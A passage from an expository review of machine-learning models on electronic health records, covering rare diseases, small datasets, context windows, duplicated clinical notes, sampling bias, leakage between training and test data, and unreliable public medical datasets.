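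Rare events are also hard to predict with models that simulate futures. At a risk of 0.15%, there is a 91% chance that none of 64 simulated futures contains the disease. Even for a patient at ten times that risk, the chance is 38%. Many patients therefore tie at an estimated risk of zero, and the model cannot rank them. Three such models that Gao and colleagues trained for comparison scored between 0.498 and 0.516 on pancreatic cancer, about the same as guessing. RAVEN avoids these ties because it outputs a score for every code directly. Ties do not fully explain the low scores, though, because raising the number of simulations to 256 did not close the gap with RAVEN.

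Models can also rank a common disease above rarer ones with similar symptoms, even in patients who have the rarer ones. Waxler and colleagues followed patients who were later diagnosed with one of nine joint and connective tissue diseases. Comet gave most of them at least a 10% risk of osteoarthritis, the most common of the nine, whichever disease they turned out to have. For the eight other diseases, the correct diagnosis never ranked first.

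Disease names can help a language model make up for some of the missing records, because its training text may describe a rare infection that few patients in the dataset had. *EHRAdapt* (2026) trained language models further on health records and combined each code with the meaning of its description. For six rare diseases, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.233 to 0.247, compared with 0.190 for the best competing method. Leaving out the descriptions lowered performance by 3.6 to 5.1 percentage points for the rare diseases and by 1.3 to 2.5 for seven frequent ones.

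### Children

Comet's developers excluded children, because their care follows different patterns, with routine check-ups, growth charts and doses that depend on age. Curiosity includes 49 million patients under 18. These are its AUROCs by age:

| Age | Readmission within 30 days | New asthma | Sickle cell crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 28 days | 0.718 | – | – |
| 28 days to 12 months | 0.788 | – | – |
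| 13 to 23 months | 0.818 | – | – |
| 2 to 5 years | 0.854 | 0.785 | 0.847 |
| 6 to 11 years | 0.843 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| 12 to 17 years | 0.841 | 0.742 | 0.829 |
| Adults | 0.799 | 0.769 | 0.915 |

The model did better for most children than for adults on readmission, about equally well on asthma, and worse on sickle cell crisis, a painful complication of an inherited blood disease. Newborns had the lowest score for readmission, perhaps because they have almost no history for the model to learn from. Cells are blank for age groups in which the diseases were too rare to measure performance reliably, even in a test set drawn from 19 million patients.

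A difference in AUROC between ages does not show whether the model had enough data on children, because the task may be easier at some ages. Nagarathnam and colleagues did not compare Curiosity with a model trained only on children's data, which would be a better test.

### Simpler models with few patients

Most hospitals and research groups have thousands of patients rather than millions. In 2019, *Deep learning and alternative learning strategies for retrospective real-world clinical data* found that conventional methods beat deep learning on most of its small clinical datasets. Deep learning was competitive only on the largest dataset, which had about 100,000 cases, and its lead there was not decisive. According to *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, deep networks tend to overfit in typical biomedical studies, which have at most a few thousand patients.

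*Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* (Hama, 2025) reviewed 84 studies and found that those with more training patients reported higher AUROCs (P = 0.02). This is weak evidence that more data improves performance, because the studies predicted different outcomes in different populations, and 59 of the 84 had a high risk of bias.

Pretraining does not always rescue a small dataset. EHRSHOT is a public set of 6,739 Stanford patients for testing models on few labelled examples. Its reference model, CLMBR, is a network of about 140 million parameters pretrained on 2.57 million patients from the same institution. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) lists its AUROCs beside those of simpler methods:

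| Task | CLMBR | Boosted decision trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital outcomes, average of three | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.719 |
| New diagnoses, average | 0.707 | 0.719 | 0.749 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.813 | 0.824 | 0.856 |
| Celiac disease | 0.557 | 0.723 | 0.758 |

The pretrained network was clearly better at predicting hospital outcomes, such as a long stay or a readmission. These are common, so the final layer had many positive examples to learn from. For new diagnoses, which are rare, logistic regression scored highest on average. The figures for individual diagnoses are imprecise, since the test set for celiac disease, for example, had only 21 positive examples. But a team with so few cases has no good reason to assume that a larger model will do better, and a regression takes minutes to try.

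### Pretraining elsewhere and repeated passes

A hospital with few patients can start from a model pretrained on data from elsewhere, or train on its own data many times over. To compare these options, Sun and colleagues pretrained models of 160 million parameters on 6 billion tokens from different sources, trained each one further on labelled data from American patients, and tested it on 11 diseases.

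| Pretraining data | Average AUROC | Sensitivity at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 34.3% |
| 6 billion distinct tokens from Taiwan | 0.898 | 36.6% |
| 100 million distinct American tokens, 60 passes | 0.910 | 39.0% |
| 100 million American tokens, 30 passes, and 3 billion from Taiwan | 0.912 | 40.2% |

Pretraining on records from another country helped, even though Taiwan's codes, patients and health system are different. A local dataset one-sixtieth the size helped more when the model passed through it 60 times. Mixing the two datasets was slightly better on average but worse for kidney cancer, where the AUROC fell from 0.861 to 0.838. Pretraining would probably have helped more if there had been fewer labelled patients for the final training.

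Sixty passes over the training data did not ruin this model, but each additional pass helps less. Every pass shows the network the same patients, so eventually it can lower the training loss only by memorizing them. The RAVEN results suggest that data can be repeated safely by stopping training when the validation loss stops falling and by using a smaller model for a smaller dataset.

Pretraining helps most when a hospital has almost no labels. Gao and colleagues applied the pretrained model RAVEN to Stanford's EHRSHOT dataset without training it on any Stanford data. RAVEN could use only a quarter of the data rows because of coding differences, but for lupus and hypertension it still outperformed four other models, including CLMBR, that had each learned from up to 128 labelled examples per class. When those models could use all of the labelled Stanford patients, the best of them beat RAVEN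 on all six diseases.

Earlier training on health records also helps language models when labels are few. *EHR-R1* (2025) tested two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, giving each up to 128 examples per EHRSHOT task. The version with earlier training on health records averaged an AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.600 for the original. The gain came mainly from hospital outcomes and laboratory results, as with CLMBR, and much less from new diagnoses.

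### Synthetic records

A model that simulates patients' futures can also write records of fictional patients, which developers could add to a small training set. The records can look convincing. Waxler and colleagues had Comet generate a year of events for 20,000 patients, 25 times each. Only 0.011% of the diagnosis codes were invalid, and diagnoses, drugs and tests occurred about as often as in the patients' real records. CEHR-GPT, a 2024 model, also produced synthetic records that reproduced many patterns of real ones.

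However, realistic records are not necessarily useful training data, and neither of these results shows that adding them improves a prediction model. In principle, a generator cannot add facts about a disease that were missing from its own training data. Suppose a hospital has 20 patients with a rare disease that affects men and women equally, and by chance 14 of them are men. A generator trained on these patients might produce 2,000 synthetic ones, of whom 1,400 are men. A statistician would estimate the share of men at 48% to 86% from the real patients, a range that includes the true 50%. The estimate from the synthetic patients would be 68% to 72%, which is narrower but excludes the true share.

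Synthetic records are more likely to help if the generator was trained on many more patients than the hospital has. Using them is then another way to pretrain on other hospitals' data, and they also reproduce those hospitals' coding habits and errors.

### Measuring the need for one task

No scaling law or rule of thumb can tell a hospital how many patients it needs for a particular prediction, but a learning curve can give an estimate. Developers train the same model on growing random samples of their patients and test it on the same held-out group each time. An invented hospital with 4,000 patients might get these AUROCs:

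| Training patients | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.760 |
| 2,000 | 0.74 | 0.770 |
| 4,000 | 0.77 | 0.775 |

The network gained 0.04 from the first doubling of patients and 0.03 from the second, three-quarters as much. If the gains keep shrinking at that rate, the network would reach about 0.79 with 8,000 patients and would never exceed 0.86, however many were added. The regression's gains halve with each doubling, so it would reach only 0.778 with 8,000 patients. The hospital should use the regression now and try the network again when it has twice as many patients. This forecast holds only if the extra patients come from the same hospital.

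## Very long records, repeated text and large unrepresentative samples

Adding more patients usually improves a model, but some faults in large datasets do not shrink as the datasets grow. Some records are too long for the model to process. Staff copy much of the text from earlier notes. Even a sample of 100 million patients can misrepresent a population, with a margin of error so small that the wrong estimate looks certain.

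### Records longer than the model's window

A model for token sequences has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. In the MIMIC-IV scaling study, Zhang and colleagues used a window of 2,048 tokens. The median training record had 308 tokens and three-quarters had no more than 1,028, so most records fitted in the window. The longest had 217,971 tokens, enough to fill 106 windows.

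Engineers can cut a long record into pieces for training. An earlier method joined all patients' records end to end before cutting, so one piece could contain the end of one patient's record and the start of another's, and the model learned to predict one person's events from another's. Zhang and colleagues cut each patient's record separately, but the model still processes each piece without the earlier ones.

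For prediction, engineers usually truncate the record, keeping only the latest tokens. The same number of tokens can cover very different periods. If an intensive care patient generates 500 tokens a day, a window of 2,048 tokens covers about four days. For someone who sees a doctor twice a year and generates 30 tokens per visit, the same window covers 34 years. Truncation therefore removes the most history from the sickest patients, and a diabetes diagnosis from ten years ago may be among the first entries removed.

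A model that simulates patients' futures has to fit the simulated events into its context window along with the patient's history. Nagarathnam and colleagues discarded simulations that ran out of tokens before they were complete. When their Epic model, Curiosity-0826-4B, predicted the length of a hospital stay, they discarded every simulation that had not reached discharge. Simulations of long and eventful stays are the most likely to run out of tokens, so discarding them makes the predicted stays shorter than they would be if every simulation could finish.

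A longer window would help, but a standard transformer compares every token with every other, so four times as many tokens require about 16 times as much computation for these comparisons.

### Fewer events and fewer codes

Engineers can also shorten the record. Curiosity's developers kept only the latest value of each type of vital sign in every six-hour window. Without this step, frequent measurements would have taken up a disproportionate share of the sequence. But if a nurse measures blood pressure every 15 minutes, this method discards 23 of every 24 readings. It could therefore remove all trace of a dangerous drop at 3 am that staff had corrected by 6 am.

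Dropping rare codes keeps the vocabulary small and excludes tokens that would appear too rarely for the model to learn. Curiosity has tokens only for numeric laboratory tests with at least 400,000 results in the dataset, which leaves about 1,000 tests. For tests with results in words, such as "positive", the minimum is 22,000 results, which leaves about 5,000 tests. Each cut-off keeps about 99.2% of results. The excluded 0.8% of numeric results is still roughly 250 million results, probably including many from tests that doctors order only for rare diseases.

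A cut-off can also be too strict for common purposes. Comet had tokens for only the 10,000 most frequent procedures. Curiosity instead included procedures with at least 10,000 instances, which added stem cell transplants, among others.

### From ten equal groups to 30 unequal ones

Comet divided the results of each laboratory test into ten groups of equal size. Most results are near normal, so most of the boundaries are too, and the highest group can stretch from slightly raised to life-threatening. Curiosity's developers replaced the ten groups with 30, as follows:

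1. They took a standard bell curve and cut off the lowest and highest 0.1%, which became two groups of their own.
2. They divided the range in between into 28 intervals of equal width and calculated the percentage of the curve in each. The two middle intervals hold about 8.7% each, and the outermost about 0.1%.
3. For every combination of test and unit, they found the results at those percentiles and used them as boundaries.

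The middle of the range has about the same resolution as before, but around nine groups now cover what used to be the top tenth. Suppose potassium results follow a bell curve with an average of 4.2 mEq/L and a standard deviation of 0.5. With ten equal groups, every result above 4.8 gets the same token. The highest of the new groups starts at about 5.7, so 5.5 and 7.0 get different tokens, though 6.0 and 7.0 still share one.

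Curiosity's average error in predicting four laboratory values was 18% to 46% lower than Comet's, with the largest improvement for HDL cholesterol. Curiosity's larger size may account for part of the improvement.

### One token or several

*Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* reports a better-controlled experiment from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Researchers trained eight versions of one transformer on the records of about two million patients, varying three choices in every combination, and compared the versions on 74 prediction tasks.

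| Choice | Average gain in AUROC | Tasks improved | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token for a test and its result, instead of separate tokens | 0.008 | 73 of 74 | 39.5% less |
| Time as the patient's age in days at each token, instead of extra time tokens | 0.007 | 71 of 74 | 9.6% less |
| Separate events for ordering, collecting and reporting a test | 0.007 | 64 of 74 | 35.6% more |

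Combining a test code and its result into a single token worked better than using separate tokens. The gain was the same when both versions received the same number of events, so it did not come from shorter sequences fitting more history into the window. It disappeared when the test results were removed and only the codes were left. With separate tokens, the network has to learn from limited data that "9th decile" means high blood sugar after a glucose code and poor kidney function after a creatinine code, whereas a combined token already contains the pairing.

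The model did slightly worse with extra time tokens than with only the order of events. However, the Toronto researchers tested only prediction from the network's internal features and did not simulate futures. Time tokens could still be useful for a model like Curiosity, which needs some way to determine when a simulated year has passed.

When the researchers applied the Toronto models to MIMIC-IV, which comes from another hospital, 69.8% of the events had no matching token in the models' fixed vocabulary. The best Toronto model had an average AUROC of 0.815 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.842 for one trained on that dataset. Differences between children and adult patients may explain part of the gap. Single tokens still had an advantage, but the other two choices no longer made a significant difference.

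### What a longer window adds

In *Context Clues*, Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2024) tested four network designs with windows from 512 to 16,384 tokens. They trained each on the records of 2.5 million patients and evaluated it on 14 tasks from EHRSHOT, a Stanford benchmark. The best was Mamba, which updates a running summary as it reads, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the record. With the longest window, Mamba had an average AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.777 for the earlier model CLMBR with a window of 512. The difference in design may account for part of this gain.

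Hyena, another design for long sequences, performed much worse on inputs longer than 4,096 tokens. Events late in a record were harder to predict than early ones, whereas in ordinary text later words tend to be easier. The researchers suggest that diseases become more varied with age, which would make older history less useful.

They also divided patients into quarters by how often codes recur in their records. The table gives Mamba's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better.

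| Window | Least repetitive | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 0.0644 | 0.0737 | 0.0744 | 0.0790 |
| 16,384 tokens | 0.0605 | 0.0670 | 0.0700 | 0.0746 |

The longer window helped every group but hardly narrowed the gap between the first and the last. Repetition itself may not cause that gap, because patients with repetitive records are often sicker, and the Brier score tends to be higher when outcomes are more common. The repetition measure also treats an informative repeated blood test in intensive care the same as a hypertension code that a clinic enters at every visit for billing.

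Extending a model's context window after training takes a lot of computation. Curiosity's developers doubled their model's window from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens in a second stage of training, which used 74% more computation than the first. A standard extension method had worked for their smaller models, but the large model failed to end hospital stays when the history was long, so they abandoned the method.

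### Copied notes

Clinical notes are far longer than the coded part of a record, and much of their text is repeated from earlier notes. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. The study counted a word as duplicate if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates. Slightly more than half of the duplicate text came from the same author's earlier notes and the rest from colleagues' notes.

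The share of repeated text rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because the collection starts in January 2015, so text copied from a 2014 note would count as new. But *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* found the same trend at another academic centre, where median redundancy rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. In the 2018 notes, clinicians had typed 29.4% of the text, while 55.9% came from templates and 14.7% was copied.

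Stricter definitions give lower figures. *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries, counted whole sentences that nearly match an earlier one from the same hospital stay. These made up 19.9% of sentences, and 484 of 500 stays had at least one.

Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a sensible response to software that requires a new document for every visit, since old facts often remain true and a busy reader may open only the latest note. But copying also carries forward errors and outdated facts. Suppose a patient arrives at hospital on the blood thinner warfarin, and a doctor stops it on day 3. If staff copy the original drug list into every daily note until day 10, the chart lists warfarin ten times but records only once that the doctor stopped it. A program that counts mentions would wrongly conclude that the patient is still taking warfarin.

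A language model may do no better. HIT Consultant (2026) quotes Eyal Klang of Mount Sinai, whose research found that current models tend to accept confident medical language as true even when it is clearly wrong. The model's summary of the chart could therefore repeat the outdated drug list, and the next doctor could copy the summary.

### What repetition does to training

Training adds up the loss over all tokens, so a paragraph that occurs 20 times counts 20 times. Patients with many notes therefore have more influence, and their peculiarities can look like general facts. *Redundancy-Aware Topic Modeling for Patient Record Notes* describes a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same notes. The program linked breast cancer with glaucoma, an unrelated eye disease, because very few patients had both diseases and those patients had unusually many notes.

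In *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora*, Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad (2013) found that repeated text distorts word statistics. Two notes about the same patient shared 29% of their word sequences on average, compared with 2.9% for notes about different patients with the same chronic disease. Removing near-copies before the analysis gave significantly better results, even though it left less text.

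Repetition also affects evaluation. If engineers split a dataset by note instead of by patient, copies of the same paragraph end up in both the training and test data. Copied text is also easy to predict, so a language model can lower its average loss by learning to copy.

Text generated by a language model can also be repetitive and unrepresentative. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) examined a training set that a language model had written from patient records. The model had generated the most text from long, complex records, so terse notes and rare diseases had less weight. According to the paper, when a model is trained on billions of such tokens, the distinct content may amount to only a tenth of that total. Removing duplicates improved the network trained on this text.

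### Language models reading long charts

Hospitals now use language models to summarize charts and answer questions about them. An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues evaluated one such assistant, built into Epic's record system, at a health system with seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the assistant generated 706 summaries and used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. The researchers split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 statements, and an automatic checker flagged 11.79% of these as hallucinations (made-up statements). When the assistant summarized the same case twice, the summaries had the same meaning in 37.9% of 385 pairs.

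The error rate is uncertain. The checker agreed with doctors on 96.95% of statements, but it was tested on only five summaries. If all its disagreements were false alarms, the true rate would be about 9%, and if all were missed errors, about 15%. The 5.8% is also hard to interpret because it does not show how many important facts were in the notes that the assistant left out. Half the text in a chart may be duplicate and many notes are irrelevant to the current problem, so a good summary might need few of them.

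Summarizing a single hospital stay is easier. Stanford University (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit received AI-written discharge summaries every morning. TechTarget reports that the doctors used the text in 57% of cases. They commented on the safety of 100 summaries and noted omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They judged that 88% had no potential for harm.

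Human review does not reliably catch the errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a test of an AI summary tool on 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health. Junior doctors changed less of the AI drafts than of summaries written by physicians, but senior doctors found more errors in the AI drafts.

None of these evaluations compared short charts with long ones, or charts with and without copied text. They show that the summaries contain errors and gaps, but not how much of this comes from the volume of the record.

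### Retrieving passages and removing copies

Retrieval gives the model only part of the chart. A program splits the notes into passages, converts each passage and the question into embeddings, and passes on only the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This takes little compute and works with charts of any length, but the model cannot use a fact that the search missed. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians used retrieval with OpenAI's GPT-4o to prepare patient histories. They found the histories clear and mostly accurate, but had to correct errors in 40% of cases and judged 45% not thorough enough.

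Doctors use such systems anyway. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, counted 14,910 conversations with a retrieval assistant over five months at a European university hospital. This count measures demand for the assistant but doesn't show how accurate it was.

Copied text makes retrieval worse. If staff have copied the best-matching paragraph into 12 daily notes, a program that returns ten passages may return that paragraph ten times. Removing duplicates first would make room for nine other passages.

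Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, built a program for this called TRACE. It works in two stages:

1. Epic's database records which templates and earlier notes an author drew on. TRACE compares each of these sources with the finished note, finds the longest stretch of text they share, and repeats the search on what remains. It ignores matches under 50 characters.
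2. For text without such records, it looks for repeated sentences and paragraphs. It treats a passage found in more than five patients as a template, and one found more than once in the same patient as a copy.

TRACE deletes templates entirely and keeps only the first instance of copied text. For 1,000 patients at Stanford, it removed 47.3% of the text, an average of 220,167 tokens per patient. In the warfarin example, it could reduce the ten mentions of the drug to one and keep the single note that the doctor had stopped it.

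Shortening the notes hardly changed accuracy, measured by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number from 0 to 1. Average F1 changed by −0.009 to +0.004 for finding facts in the chart and by −0.011 to +0.018 for predicting outcomes. The language models in the fact-finding tests had context windows of a million tokens, so the original notes often fitted too. A model with a smaller window might benefit more from shortened notes.

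The main gain was therefore lower cost. For one query per hospital encounter at a large academic centre, the researchers projected net savings of $1.00 million to $13.58 million over three years, depending on the model's price. However, TRACE can delete template text that is true and important. For example, "The patient denies chest pain, shortness of breath, fever or chills" is long enough for TRACE to delete once it occurs in more than five patients.

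### The error of a very large sample

Longer windows and cleaner notes do not change which people are in the data. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the error this causes in an average:

average in the records − average in the population = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that the records cover. Across the whole population, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and r is the correlation between being in the records (1 or 0) and the outcome. If sick people are more likely to have a record, r is positive. The error depends on the share of people covered but not their number, so a country ten times the size with the same f, r and σ would have the same error.

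A truly random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting the two errors equal gives the size of the random sample that would be as accurate as the records:

effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × r²)

Comet's 118 million patients correspond to about 35% of the American population. With f = 0.35 and r = 0.005, the effective sample size is 0.35 / (0.65 × 0.000025), or about 21,500. The value of r is an assumption, because calculating it would require data on the people missing from the records. The table shows what an r of 0.005 would mean for a disease that affects 10% of the population, next to a case in which people with the disease are twice as likely as others to be in the records.

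| | Almost equal coverage | Twofold difference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the disease who are in the records | 35.7% | 63.6% |
| Share of other people who are in the records | 34.9% | 31.8% |
| Correlation r | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| Frequency of the disease in the records | 10.2% | 18.2% |
| Effective sample size | 21,500 | 13 |

An error of 0.2 percentage points is harmless for most purposes, but the stated precision is misleading. The usual formula for 118 million patients gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.199% to 10.210%, which excludes the true value of 10%. Adding patients selected with the same bias makes the interval even narrower. In the second column, 118 million records are no better than 13 people chosen at random. Real collections may be closer to the second column than the first, since ill people see doctors more often and leave more data.

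### From averages to predictions

Meng's formula concerns averages, whereas a model estimates risk for people with particular inputs. An effective sample size of 21,500 therefore does not mean that a model has learned only as much as it could from 21,500 patients. If older people are over-represented but the model receives each patient's age, its estimate for a 70-year-old can still be right, and having more 70-year-olds in the data makes that estimate more precise.

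An unrepresentative sample biases a model's predictions if people with the outcome are more likely to be in the records than others with the same inputs. If they are k times as likely, the odds of the outcome in the records are k times the true odds. With k = 2, a true risk of 10% becomes 18%. If k is the same for everyone, patients stay in the right order, so calibration gets worse but the AUROC doesn't change. If k is 2 in cities and 1 in the countryside, a rural patient with a true risk of 15% ranks below an urban patient with a true risk of 10%.

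The formula does apply directly to a model's average error on test patients, because that error is also an average. If the model does better on people with full records, a larger test set from the same records will give a more precise score that is just as inflated. The problem disappears only if the hospital uses the model on the same kind of patients as those in its records.

**Weighting** can reduce r. Suppose people over 65 make up 17% of a population but 34% of the records. Engineers multiply each older patient's contribution by 17/34, or 0.5, and each younger patient's by 83/66, or 1.26. Unequal weights make estimates less stable. The usual measure of this loss is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. Here it is 0.89, so 100 weighted patients give about as precise an estimate as 89 unweighted ones. This loss matters little in a large dataset. If weighting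 halves r from 0.005 to 0.0025, the effective sample size rises roughly fourfold, to about 86,000.

As with volunteer cohorts, weights correct only for characteristics recorded in both the dataset and the population. If people enter the records because they are ill, a small random sample may be more useful than any weights. In the twofold example, a survey of 2,000 randomly chosen people would typically miss the true frequency of the disease by 0.7 percentage points, whereas the 118 million records miss it by 8.2 points.

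## Checking datasets before training and after deployment

Developers usually discover a fault in their data through a poor test score. If the test data have the same fault, the score looks good and nobody investigates. An audit therefore has to cover how both the training and test data were produced. It also has to continue after a hospital starts using the model, because patients and records change.

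### Leaks between training and test data

Leakage means that a model gets information in training or testing that it would not have for a new patient. It often happens because the same patient appears in both sets. Suppose a hospital has five chest X-rays of each patient, and a program assigns each image at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing. For any test image, the chance that the patient's other four images are also all in the test set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Nearly every test image therefore comes from a patient whose other X-rays were used in training, and a network that recognizes that patient's pacemaker can repeat the diagnosis it learned. Assigning all of a patient's images to the same set prevents this.

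Merging public datasets can reintroduce duplicates. One team publishes a collection, a second team combines it with others under a new name, and a third team trains on the combined set and tests on the original, believing they are separate. If 30% of the test images are copies of training images, and the network is right on 99% of the copies and 70% of the rest, its measured accuracy is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.70, or about 79%, instead of 70%. Hashes find exact copies, but a cropped or resized image has a different hash, so engineers also need to look for images with nearly identical embeddings.

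Artificial patients can also leak information between the training and test sets. When few patients have the outcome, developers often add artificial ones using SMOTE, which creates a new patient between two real ones. From a 70-year-old with a glucose of 200 mg/dL and a 74-year-old with 220, it might create a 72-year-old with 210. If developers do this before splitting the data, the artificial patient can end up in the test set while both of its sources are in the training set. *Predicting stroke occurrence* (2025), a personal project page, identified more than nine published papers that made this mistake with an open stroke dataset. Performance fell when the project added artificial patients correctly.

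Other studies use inputs collected too late to predict the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* appraised eight studies of type 2 diabetes in detail. Four claimed to predict risk but used inputs from the same time as the outcome, so their models recognized diabetes that people already had. Two used self-reported diabetes as the label. One of those had the highest AUROCs in the review, 0.96 on its own data and 0.90 on outside data. The outside test did not expose the problem, because a model can also separate people who know they have diabetes from everyone else in a new population.

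Developers can also make a test set unreliable by using it repeatedly. Suppose they try 20 models, each with a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors. The best of the 20 will score about 79% by luck on 100 test patients, but only about 71% on 10,000. Scientific American's *AI in Medicine Is Overhyped* likewise describes the effect of leakage as exceptionally large for small datasets, and adds that weaker results often go unpublished. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (2023) found signs of such selection in published AUROCs, and suggested that researchers had inflated some of them by trying different analyses.

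### The COVID-19 imaging models

Several of these faults occurred together in 2020, when researchers rushed to build tools to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. In a 2021 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Michael Roberts, Derek Driggs and colleagues at the University of Cambridge examined 415 published tools and concluded that none was fit for clinical use (MIT Technology Review, 2021).

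According to IEEE Spectrum, only 62 of the 415 models passed an early check against two standard checklists for quality and reproducibility. The papers on many of the others did not describe their methods well enough for anyone to rebuild the model. The review therefore identified specific flaws in the 62 models, but for the rest it mainly found a lack of evidence that they worked.

Of the 62 studies, 16 used scans of children's lungs as the healthy examples without mentioning it, while the COVID-19 patients were adults, so a network could score well by telling children from adults. This shortcut resembles the hospital signatures in the pneumonia study, except that the developers created it themselves by combining public datasets. Roberts and colleagues called collections assembled from other collections "Frankenstein datasets" and warned that duplicates in them go unnoticed. Some studies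 did not state where their data came from.

### Popular datasets of unknown origin

The problem continued after the pandemic. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two tables of supposed patients, one for predicting stroke and one for diabetes. Both tables are on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where users share datasets and compete to build models. The team posted a preprint in February, *Nature* reported on it in April, and *BMC Medicine* published the paper in June.

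The researchers checked both tables against nine items on data provenance (where data come from and how they were collected) in TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction models. Each table scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), the university that led the study. The values also looked strange, and Хусаинов (2026) gives the details in *В популярных медицинских наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности*, a Russian account of the paper.

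| | Stroke table | Diabetes table |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 5,110 | exactly 100,000 |
| Stated source | Confidential; for teaching, not research | Several care providers, unnamed |
| Unclear in the outcome | Blocked vessel or bleeding | Type 1 or type 2 |
| Suspicious completeness or repetition | Only 0.3% of values missing, almost all of them body mass index | 6,939 rows that are exact duplicates |
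| Suspicious values | Ages stop at 82; the spread of glucose values changes abruptly partway through the patient numbers | Almost 30,000 people with a body mass index between 27 and 28 |

None of these oddities proves that someone invented the patients. Two real people can share nine rounded values, and the cluster of body mass indices could appear if someone had replaced missing values with an average. Gibson and colleagues do not claim to have proof, but they object that nobody can check whether the patients are real.

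They found 125 peer-reviewed studies that built prediction models on these tables, 103 of them on the stroke table. They also found evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice. A medical device patent cited another model, and 86 review articles cited the models. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* adds that developers built 11 more into computer or phone tools, two of which were still online. Practical recommendations appeared in 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles.

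Some articles named a source for the stroke table, but they disagreed about what it was. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* lists clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization, clinical volunteers and records from the consultancy McKinsey. At most one of these can be right, so a completed provenance statement is of little use unless someone verifies it.

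The same investigation found a collection of 1,024 photographs, supposedly of stroke patients. Many showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis with a different cause, and others showed Sylvester Stallone and George Clooney. A paper in *Scientific Reports* had used the photographs to train a stroke detector. Adrian Barnett, one of the researchers, told Kaggle that the collection was scientifically worthless, but Kaggle did not remove it. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that Kaggle acted only after a dental journal complained that some of the pictures infringed its copyright. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in June. By July, QUT had counted seven retractions of articles based on the two tables.

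The stroke table remained online. In July a new preprint justified using it on the grounds that more than 100 articles had done so, a figure taken from Barnett's own critique. Repeated use of one table is not replication, so *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of kidney models, codes reuse of the same public data separately from tests on independent patients.

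Nobody yet knows how common the problem is, because Gibson and colleagues chose two tables that were both popular and undocumented. They now plan to audit 100 Kaggle datasets. They did not test the 125 models on real patients, so their study shows that the models lack supporting evidence but not how wrong they are. Kaggle considers artificial data legitimate for developing and comparing methods, but not as primary evidence for medical decisions. Researchers can use such data openly. For example, *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* states that its 1,000 public records may or may not describe real patients and uses them only as a benchmark for methods.

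### One sepsis model, several scores

Even with real patients and clean splits, developers have to decide which of a model's predictions to count when evaluating it. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues measured how much this decision matters (*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, 2026). They trained a convolutional network on MIMIC-IV to predict every hour whether sepsis would begin within six hours. They applied it unchanged to 40,132 intensive care stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin, 10.3% of which involved sepsis.

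One study compared three common ways of scoring sepsis predictions. Continuous evaluation counts every hourly prediction before sepsis begins. Fixed-horizon evaluation counts one prediction per patient, here six hours before onset. Peak-score evaluation takes each patient's highest score.

Patients without sepsis have no onset, so researchers must also choose where these patients' data end. They can end the data at discharge or day seven, whichever comes first, or match each patient to a random patient with sepsis and stop at the same number of hours after admission as that patient's data. The table gives the AUROC in Berlin without matching, then the change that matching caused.

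| Scoring method | AUROC, Berlin | Change from matching, MIMIC-IV | Change from matching, Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.67 | −0.06 | minimal |
| Fixed horizon | 0.61 | −0.14 | minimal |
| Peak score | similar to continuous | +0.04 | +0.08 |

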